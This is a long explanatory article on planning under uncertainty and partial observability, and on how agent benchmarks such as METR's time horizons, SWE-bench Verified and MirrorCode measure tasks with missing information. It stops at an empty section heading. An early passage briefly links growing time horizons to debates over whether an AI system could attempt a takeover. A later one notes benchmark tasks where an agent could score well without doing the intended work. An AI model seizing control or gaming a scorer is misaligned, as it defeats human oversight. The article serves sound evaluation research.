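# Partial observability, underspecified goals and information gathering in evaluations of AI agents

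## What must an agent find out before it can plan?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or an email account, so that it can act in a series of steps and receive the result of each one. Researchers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring the outcome. Most of these tests state the goal and give the agent access to the necessary files. Tasks outside tests rarely come with both, so some evaluations deliberately leave out part of the task to measure whether the agent looks for the missing facts, asks a person for them, or continues without them. These evaluations take many of their terms from an older theory of planning under uncertainty, which treats what the agent doesn't know as part of the problem it has to solve.

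In a fully specified task, the instructions and environment contain everything the agent needs to succeed. For example, a test might tell the agent to open the file sales_q3.csv in the working folder, subtract refunds from gross revenue for July to September, total the result for each of four regions, and save a table sorted from highest to lowest. A manager with the same need is more likely to write, "Can you get the Q3 numbers by region to the board before Thursday?" This task is underspecified because something the agent needs to succeed is missing or open to interpretation.

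The arithmetic is the same in both versions, but the manager's message has three gaps that the test instruction does not. One is an unclear goal. "The numbers" could mean revenue before or after refunds, and Q3 could follow the calendar or the company's financial year. Both terms are ambiguous because each has more than one reasonable reading. If the board also expects a comparison with last year and the manager forgot to mention it, that information is missing, and the agent cannot recover it by rereading the message.

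The agent also lacks facts about its environment, such as where the sales file is, whether a second version exists, and whether the finance team has finished entering September's refunds. These facts don't depend on what the manager meant, and the agent can often find them out on its own by opening folders and comparing totals.

The manager also left some limits unstated. Perhaps only the finance director may send figures to the board, or the figures are confidential until the auditors have seen them. A colleague would know this, so nobody writes it down. Unstated limits are probably the hardest of these gaps to notice. An ambiguous word is visible in the request and a missing file produces an error, but an email that breaks an unwritten rule may send without any error.

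This affects how to read an agent's time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. People cite time horizons when debating whether an AI system could attempt a takeover, because any attempt would be a long project and a growing horizon suggests that AI systems are becoming able to complete longer projects. A takeover plan would also be an open-world plan, which means the planner would have to discover the relevant facts, options and obstacles while carrying it out.

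### Hidden state and belief

The standard model of an agent that cannot see everything that matters is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the settings in which researchers train and test agents, adopt it as their definition of an environment. It has these parts, illustrated here with the sales report:

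- A set of states S, the ways the world could be. One state might be "the file in the shared folder is current and the refunds are in".
- A set of actions A, such as opening a file, running a script or sending a message.
- A transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- A reward function R(s, a), which scores taking action a in state s.
- A set of observations Ω, which are the things the agent can receive: the contents of a file, an error message, a reply.
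- An observation function O(o | s, a), the probability of receiving observation o given the state and the action.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

An environment is partially observable when the agent's observations do not reveal its whole state. The hidden state consists of the facts about the environment or other actors that affect the outcome but that the agent cannot see directly. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives the example of Battleship, where each shot yields partial information about the opponent's layout. One observation is not enough to determine the state, so the agent has to take its history into account, which it could ignore if it saw the state directly. In the version that Li and colleagues use for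 language models, the history is the record of the interaction so far, and an action is mostly text that the model writes.

A history grows with every step. The agent can replace it, without losing anything that matters for the decision, with a belief state: a probability for each possible state of the world, given everything the agent has done and seen. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, write the rule for revising a belief b after action a and observation o in a form equivalent to this one:

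b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum updates the old belief to account for anything that may have changed since. The factor O then weights each possible new state by how likely the agent's latest observation would be in that state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent is 70% confident that its copy of the sales file is current. There is a 10% chance that the finance team issues a new version overnight, so before the agent checks anything the next morning, its confidence should fall to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. It then compares the file's total with the figure on the finance team's dashboard, and the two match. A current file would match 90% of the time, and an outdated one 20% of the time. The probability that the file is current and matches is therefore 0.63 × 0.9 = 0.567, and the probability that it is outdated and matches is 0.37 × 0.2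 = 0.074. Dividing 0.567 by the sum of the two gives a new confidence of about 0.88.

In the model, looking and asking are actions like any other. Comparing two totals changes nothing in the company's accounts and earns no reward itself, but a good policy may include it because reducing the agent's uncertainty leads to a better choice later. Information gathering here means any action taken to learn something, including asking a person, searching, testing and exploring.

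### An unclear goal as a hidden variable

So far the agent has known what counts as success and been unsure only about the files. The manager's message leaves the reward function itself uncertain. The same formal framework can handle this, as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed with what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ is a parameter that fixes what the human wants. At the start, only the human knows θ, but both know how likely each value is.

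Their first theorem converts any such game into a POMDP with a single decision maker, in which each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ. If the sales task had 50 states of the world and four readings of the request, the combined problem would have 200 hidden states. To act as well as possible, the robot needs only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the conversion with a kitchen in which the robot does not know which recipe the human wants. The human's latest action is the observation from which the robot has to learn.

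An unclear goal is therefore one more hidden fact, and the agent updates on evidence about it in the same way as on evidence about a file. An unstated limit, such as a rule against sending unreviewed figures, amounts to a large penalty that applies only under some values of θ. If software enforces the rule by refusing to send the message, the limit belongs in the transition function instead. The agent can then discover it by trying to send the message, which does much less harm than incurring the penalty.

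People can also make their goals easier or harder to infer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any mix, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot should make 90 paperclips only if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human were working only for herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as a plain preference for paperclips infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The paper proves that acting as an expert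 would alone is not always the best way to show a learner what one wants.

The assistance game makes the strong assumptions that the human knows θ exactly, that θ never changes, and that both parties agree beforehand on the possible values and their probabilities. A manager who has not yet thought about refunds cannot disclose a preference about them, and a question from the agent may prompt her to form one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014), in which the goal is hidden in the same way but the human is part of the environment and has no incentive to teach. Evaluations that use a simulated user, a language model that holds the withheld information and answers the tested agent's questions, seem closer to the earlier model because the simulated user usually has no stake in whether the agent learns.

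### When asking pays

An agent that knows its goal is uncertain must still decide whether to find out more. Questions take up people's time and delay the work, and an agent that asked about every word of the manager's message would be useless. The agent should weigh the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting, against the time, effort and money needed to learn it.

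Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to "the numbers" meaning revenue after refunds and 0.4 to it meaning revenue before refunds. Delivering the right version has a value of 1, and delivering the wrong one has a value of 0. If the agent guesses, it should pick the likelier reading, which has an expected value of 0.6. It can instead send a clarification request, an explicit question to a person about the task or about permission. If the manager answers correctly and the interruption reduces the value by 0.1, asking has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

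The agent may also be able to test its reading without asking the manager, by looking at last quarter's report in the archive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the old report follows the convention the manager wants now, whichever that is. If it shows revenue after refunds, the agent's confidence in that reading rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. If it shows revenue before refunds, the other reading becomes more likely, at 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Either way the agent should follow the old report, and it will be right 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8 of the time.

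Now suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for the two readings. Guessing yields 0.95 and asking still yields 0.9, so the agent should guess. Information has value only when some possible answer would change what the agent does, so the old report is now worthless too. Even if it points to the less likely reading, the agent's confidence in its first choice falls only to 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83, and the agent should still act on that choice.

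| What the agent does | Expected payoff at 0.6 / 0.4 | Expected payoff at 0.95 / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the likelier reading | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Asks, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Checks the old report, then picks the likelier reading | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With these payoffs, asking is better than guessing whenever the chance of being wrong is greater than the amount asking subtracts from the payoff. That threshold is lower when a mistake does more harm. If sending the board the wrong figures does damage worth 3, on top of losing the payoff, then guessing at 95% confidence yields an average of only 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, and the agent should ask instead. A request for permission can therefore make sense even when the agent is nearly certain of the answer.

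The order of the steps matters as well. Suppose the archive also holds the minutes of the last board meeting, which are just as reliable as the old report, and the two sources err independently. The agent starts again at 0.6 and 0.4 and can read both without penalty. When they agree, which happens 68% of the time, its confidence in the reading they support is above 0.9, and it goes ahead. When they disagree, its belief returns to 0.6 and 0.4, and it asks the manager. This policy yields about 0.93, which is slightly more than asking at once and also more than never asking, and the agent asks only about a third of the time.

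The calculation assumes that the agent has considered both readings. If the agent never thought of revenue before refunds, it would assign its own reading a probability of 1 and conclude that asking would lose 0.1 for no benefit. An agent can fail to ask because it weighs the downsides badly or because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, and the two failures look the same from outside.

### Why duration does not capture the difficulty

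An agent that neither looks nor asks succeeds at most 60% of the time, however long the report takes to write. Only an observation can raise that limit, not greater skill at writing reports. By contrast, suppose a task has 1,000 steps, everything is in view, and the agent performs each step correctly with a probability of 0.999. It completes the whole sequence about 37% of the time, and greater skill at each step would raise that figure.

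Guessing also becomes less reliable as gaps accumulate. If a task contains five independent gaps like this one and the agent must fill all of them correctly to receive any payoff, guessing succeeds less than 8% of the time. Asking about all five, at a penalty of 0.1 per question, would still leave an expected payoff of 0.5. The outcome in this example depends more on how many decisions rest on hidden facts, and on the penalty for uncovering those facts, than on the task's length in hours.

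Researchers sometimes remove partial observability from an experiment because it places many extra demands on the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grids with walls and showed it the whole grid at every step. They explain that an agent with a full view does not need to keep beliefs about hidden states, use memory, or choose between exploring and heading for the goal. They add that language model agents, including frontier ones, performed poorly and often backtracked needlessly in grids they could see only in part. Such failures would have made it hard to tell whether an agent was not pursuing the goal or was unable to reach it.

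*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares how hard the same planning problem is with and without a full view of the state. With full observation, finding the best policy is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. With partial observation over a finite number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists expect that no polynomial-time method exists for these. With no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete. Theorists believe this is easier than the partially observed problem, because a blind agent needs only a fixed list of actions, while an agent with partial observations needs an instruction for every history it might meet. With two actions and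 two possible observations at each step, there are about a million histories after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty.

The limit on the number of steps is important. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that whether any plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The same holds for the corresponding questions about POMDPs with an infinite horizon. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, a longer version of the paper, explains that the result depends on an infinite or indefinite horizon and on having only probabilistic information about the state. Many real projects have an indefinite horizon because they end when they succeed or when somebody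 gives up. Discounting makes the problem easier. When later rewards count for less and less, an agent can stop looking ahead at some depth and lose very little. Hsu and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value, though not always quickly.

Planning can be hard even with full information. The polynomial-time result measures effort relative to the size of an explicit list of all the states, which is not how people describe an environment such as an office. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of the field, notes that when the world is described compactly, by a few features and rules, planning can be PSPACE-complete even with a known starting point and perfectly predictable actions.

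These are all worst-case results, which show that some problems in a class are very hard but do not predict the difficulty of a typical task. Hsu and colleagues discuss a test problem called Tag, in which a robot chases a target that it can see only when both are in the same cell of a 29-cell grid. Tag has 870 states and was among the largest POMDPs anyone had attempted when it was introduced. Two years later an algorithm found a good approximate solution in under a minute, and a method by Hsu and two colleagues then reduced that to under five seconds. Hsu and colleagues explain that the robot always knows its own position, so the beliefs it can reach fill only a small part of the space of possible beliefs. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that a measure of this reachable part tracks difficulty far better than the number of states does, at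 least on several small benchmark problems.

Informative observations help in a similar way. Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, showed that if different beliefs about the state lead to sufficiently different observations, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than a polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Dobson and colleagues get the same kind of guarantee from a weaker condition. They require that a guess based on a single observation identify the true state with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certain to be right. For 99% certainty, seven steps are enough when ρ is 0.5, and 90 when ρ is 0.05. The agent never learns which guess was right, but it can track the probabilities and plan with them.

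In the formula for computing time, the number of steps in the task appears in the exponent only inside a logarithm, while ρ, which measures how much each observation reveals, divides the whole exponent. Doubling the length of the task therefore adds a fixed amount to the exponent, whereas halving what each observation reveals doubles it. Within the theory, a long task with revealing observations can be far more tractable than a shorter one with poor observations. The formula gives an upper limit on the running time of one algorithm, not a forecast for language models, which do not plan by running such algorithms.

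Even in the hardest of these problems, the planner starts with more information than the agent gets from the manager's message. In the setting that Dobson and colleagues analyse, the planner knows the probability of every transition, the reliability of every observation and the whole reward function, and lacks only the current state. The agent with the sales report has no such information. It has to find out which files exist, which people could answer a question and which rules might apply before it can assign a probability to any of them.

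## How much do time-horizon benchmarks tell the agent in advance?

The most widely quoted time horizons come from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its latest measurements, describes its tasks as "self-contained and well-specified", with success criteria that a program can check. The tasks still require some discovery, but in most of them the agent has to discover facts about files and programs and already knows what would count as success.

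### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. The remaining 66 are single steps of up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these so it could also measure early models such as GPT-2, which could not attempt anything longer.

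METR then hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR had no such times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths. In all, the study drew on more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

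Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues leave out the failures when they average people's times to get a task's length. If a task forces people to guess, those who guess wrong drop out of the average, and the task is rated shorter than its difficulty warrants. An agent that guesses wrong then counts as failing a short task. Kwa and colleagues mention this as one way their method could underestimate the models.

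Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and code inside the task environment scores the result. Where the score is a number on a scale, METR sets a threshold based on human performance and counts anything above it as a success. It then fits this formula to each agent's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

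For an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, using natural logarithms, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task. That slope is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The strongest model in the paper, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

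Human time is the only property of the task that enters the formula. Two tasks that each take a skilled person an hour count as equally hard, even if the goal is stated plainly in one and half left out in the other. This simplification works fairly well within METR's suite, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation across tasks in models' average success rate. But the tasks in the suite give the agent similar amounts of information in advance, so this fit is weak evidence that human time would predict success equally well among tasks that differ more in this respect.

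### What the agent receives and what it has to find

An HCAST task consists of instructions, starter resources (usually code, data and documentation) and a scoring function. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and METR confirmed that they were sufficient by having a person complete every task at least once. METR also designed the tasks to need little context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack.

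Some tasks nevertheless require the agent to work something out from evidence. In munge_data, which takes a person 56 minutes, the agent writes a Python script to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from example files. The rules are therefore part of the hidden state, and each example file is an observation that narrows them down.

Another task, oxdna_simple, takes a person nine minutes. The agent receives the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation, is told that they contain a bug, and has to find and fix it. One of the longest tasks, cuda_backtesting, is an eight-hour task. The agent receives a working program that tests trading strategies on past data and has to make it run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor, without changing what the program does. The agent has to find out which parts of the program take the most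 time, but it has a numerical target and can time its own attempts.

In all three tasks, the missing facts are in files that the agent can read as often as it likes, much as the sales-report agent could open folders and compare totals. None requires the agent to learn what a person meant, as the phrase "the numbers" did. Kwa and colleagues add that the suite contains no interaction with other autonomous agents, that its environments rarely change unless the agent changes them, and that very few tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent that acts on a wrong guess will often see an error message, lose a few minutes and try again, so it can do well without being good at judging when to gather information before acting.

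### Do agents do worse on messier tasks?

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the tidiness of their tasks matters. They drew up 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents than a benchmark, and two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The messiness score is the number of features present, from 0 to 16. Several of the features concern information:

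- **Information seeking required:** the task calls for information that the agent would not already know, such as how an unfamiliar system responds to probing.
- **Non-explicit scoring description:** the instructions omit something about the scoring, and the omission leaves the agent unsure what to do.
- **Implicit generalisability required:** an agent could satisfy the stated conditions with something useless, and the scoring checks for this. One example in the paper is a small language model that meets its accuracy target but needs a minute to produce each token.
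- **No provided verification mechanism:** the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer partway through.
- **Difficult counterfactuals:** the agent cannot easily tell whether its own action or something else caused an effect.

Others concern limited resources, irreversible mistakes, opponents that exploit weaknesses, real-time coordination, and changing environments. A changing environment affects information indirectly, because facts the agent has already checked can go out of date.

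The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

They then subtracted the success rate predicted by each task's length from its actual success rate. Each additional messiness feature was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. The R² was 0.251, so the messiness score accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. Other factors also made some tasks unusually hard or easy, and these were partly the same across models, since the models' departures from the predicted rates had an average correlation of 0.38.

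The 8.1-point figure averages very different features. It gives a hidden scoring rule the same weight as a requirement that the agent modify its own code, so it doesn't show how much missing information hurts performance. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose features partly because they expected current models to struggle with them. This probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would with an impartial list, and makes it less reliable for models released much later.

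This slope cannot reliably predict how agents would do on a task such as the research paper. The paper's score of 12 is 8.8 above the average, so the line predicts a success rate about 70 percentage points lower. An agent that succeeds half the time at average messiness would then have a success rate of about −20%, which is impossible, so the relationship cannot stay linear over that range. If each additional feature instead cut the success rate by the same proportion, the rate would fall from 50% to about 11%. Because no tasks score above 8, the data cannot show which pattern is closer to the truth, or whether certain combinations of features lower success more than either pattern implies.

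Agents did worse on messier tasks, but messiness did not visibly slow their improvement, at least within the range of scores that the suite covers. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier parts of the suite. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slowing down.

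A small experiment with one HCAST task shows how hard it is to predict the effect of any single change. In the original version, the agent has to search nested folders for a fact from "the AR report". METR made a harder version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names, and saying only that the answer was somewhere in the resources folder. The time humans needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50% across about a hundred runs. The document was actually named "ARA report", so with the original instructions o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing and guessed. With the vaguer instructions, it searched more widely and found the document more often.

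### The knowledge that insiders bring

Messiness scores describe the task, but how much a worker has to find out also depends on the worker. Kwa and colleagues studied this using five open issues, which are requests to fix or improve the software, from one of METR's own code repositories. They split one issue in two to make six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers had taken, had outside contractors attempt some of the tasks, and ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on all of them. Maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, as they would when reviewing a colleague's code.

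| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (grade) | o1's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten Python files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the three models never completed it in about 30 runs.

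The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but roughly as well as the contractors' times would. For example, o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. With the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, the formula predicts that o1 would succeed on the four tasks that have both times about 80% of the time using the maintainers' times, and about a third of the time using the contractors'. Its average grade on those tasks was 0.43. The match with the contractors' times is loose at best, because an average grade is not quite a success rate, and o1 did well on two of the tasks and failed the other two every time.

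The text of two issues may explain part of that split. Issue 1 included an error message with the name of the file the program had failed to write. Issue 8 had a title and one sentence about a statistical procedure that did not reweight its data. A maintainer would know which procedure, which weights and why it mattered. The contractor spent nearly two hours on Issue 8 and the result still needed changes, while none of the three models earned any credit for it. Two issues are too few to show a pattern, and Issue 8 may have been harder in other ways.

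METR observed a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from public code repositories. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has already had a few hours to learn the codebase. METR's contractors, who lacked that preparation, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues from the "less than 15 minutes" category.

Kwa and colleagues give three examples of context a maintainer may have: remembering earlier bugs in the same software, knowing where things are in the code, and knowing whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An outsider can eventually reconstruct much of the first two by reading, and the contractors' extra hour or more gives an idea of how long that takes. But reading won't reveal the organisation's preference if nobody has written it down.

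Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the repository used, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. So although the contractors and models performed similarly, more general knowledge wouldn't necessarily help the models as much as it would help the contractors.

METR now advises reading its time horizons as a measure of work by someone with little or no prior context, such as a new employee or a freelancer. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. A job that takes an insider five minutes can count as a task of more than an hour, much of it spent finding out what the insider already knows. Time horizons therefore include some information gathering, but only where the information was available to the outsider.

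### Guessing before reading

Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of the runs, because the success rates don't show how the agents dealt with what they didn't know. They found that the models tended to assume they already knew how to do a task, and reconsidered only after something failed. In one task, the instructions said that the agent could read about a programming interface in a local file. Even agents that eventually succeeded usually guessed the interface's addresses first and opened the file only after an error. In another task, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. The best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified the right one.

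Guessing first can be reasonable when a wrong guess only produces an error message. The transcripts suggest that agents kept guessing first even when wrong guesses had worse consequences. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required the agent to identify a hidden function that it could not probe freely. An agent in that position has to choose its probes carefully, and it gets little feedback on whether its current answer is right.

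Kwa and colleagues also classified a sample of failed runs. In 16 of o1's 32 failures, the agent gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it, often before it had looked at all the relevant code or information. The same was true of 8 of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model. The researchers point out that o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did, so the larger share doesn't show that newer models had become less thorough.

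All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one of the weaknesses has since diminished. In a March 2026 analysis of how sensitive its results were to its modelling choices, METR listed the public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 had not scored perfectly. One was a symbolic regression task from the same family as the hidden-function tasks above. Opus 4.5 never solved it, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, solved it 83% of the time. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Both models scored 0% on another listed task, local_research/which_does_worse, which, judging by its name, requires searching local documents.

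A newer model identified a hidden function that an earlier one could not, but this improvement on one task does not establish whether newer agents read the documentation before they act. The wider problem seems to have remained. According to a published summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), the best agents nearly saturated METR's benchmark, but their judgement was much weaker. They made critical errors on tasks that are hard to "hill-climb", where an agent cannot improve its answer in small steps guided by a score.

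### How vague tasks leave a benchmark

Benchmark designers have a good reason to prefer tidy tasks. Suppose a program grades the manager's sales report and accepts only revenue after refunds. An agent that reasonably chose revenue before refunds would fail, and its failure would reflect luck more than ability. A vague task with one accepted answer is a bad test if the agent has nobody to ask, so designers usually remove it.

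OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented SWE-bench Verified as a human-validated subset of SWE-bench that would more reliably measure how well models solve real software issues. OpenAI also used the benchmark to track how well its models could act autonomously, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes three faults in the original SWE-bench. Many task statements allowed several valid interpretations, while the tests covered only one. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct repairs, and others could fail because of the computer's setup. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept 500. The reviewers were looking for all three faults, so not all of the excluded problems were vague. But the selection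 deliberately removed vague tasks, so success on the remaining 500 cannot show how an agent would have handled them.

OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that remained after filtering and that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026.

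METR has similarly revised its own suite. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 tasks and removed 15, expanding the suite from 170 to 228. It also revised another 53, either by changing the task or by correcting the estimate of how long it takes. It says the removals and revisions generally dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks in which an agent could easily score well without doing the intended work. These repairs are sensible, though confusing descriptions are also normal in requests at work.

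The new version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated", and since May 2026 METR's results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding longer tasks would extend the scale but would not by itself make the tasks less fully specified.

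In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the original paper's main authors on the limits of its method. He says the tasks differ from real work partly in needing little context and being clearly defined. He adds that every task is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve collaboration. None of METR's tasks includes a back-and-forth conversation with a person. He therefore sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without any feedback.

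The note also describes a problem with automatic scoring that better instructions would not solve. AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks resembles the training and may overstate how well the models do elsewhere. To avoid that, METR would have to build more realistic gradable tasks than the companies have, which the author considers hard. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an algorithm scores it.

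### Weeks of work from a precise specification

MirrorCode, a newer benchmark, separates the length of a task from the vagueness of its goal more clearly than METR's main suite does. METR funded it and developed it with the research institute Epoch AI. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) presented the first results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent rebuilds an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, data tools, interpreters and cryptography software. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI assistance 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001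 tests, and Epoch AI describes them as nearly perfect.

A MirrorCode task gives the agent a lot to build but leaves little doubt about what to build. According to Epoch AI, the original program, its documentation and a set of test examples "act as a precise specification" of how the new program should behave. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original. Epoch AI withholds 34% of the tests on average so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising the answers to the examples. An agent that is unsure how a command should behave can check the material it was given, and never has to find out what a person had in mind. Even a MirrorCode task that takes weeks therefore specifies the goal more fully than the manager's one-line request for a sales report.

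Agents are still far from solving the whole benchmark. When the benchmark came out, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Memorisation may also have contributed to the successes, since the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI tested for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised. It concludes that memorisation was not the main factor in the results, but cannot rule out that it helped.

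Agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's main suite, and METR has suggested two explanations. One is that MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification to check their work against. The other is that AI companies already train their models on similar tasks. These explanations are hard to separate, because tasks with precise, checkable specifications are also easy to train on.

A 2026 analysis of METR's main suite looked for features that might explain why agents do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length. It used GPT-5.4 to grade each HCAST and RE-Bench task on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent can easily check its score and whether familiar methods are enough. It then compared these features with how far four recent models' success rates were above or below those predicted from their time horizons. The three features that had seemed most promising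 had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. The only feature to reach statistical significance was whether familiar methods are enough, and it barely did so, on just one of three measures.

This gives little support to any simple explanation, but it is also a weak test of whether precise instructions matter. All of the tasks have automatic scoring, so they differ little in how clearly they define success, and none of the features indicated whether the instructions omitted information. Testing this would require removing information from tasks that agents can already complete.

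## How much worse do agents do when part of the task is left out?

The most direct way to measure how missing information affects an agent is to remove a known piece of information from a task the agent can already solve, leave the scoring unchanged, and run the same agent on both versions. Because the intended work is the same, a lower success rate on the altered version should come from the removal. Three benchmarks from 2026 do this with hundreds or thousands of altered requests. HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE also withhold information, but they mainly measure how well agents ask questions.

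### One file and three requests

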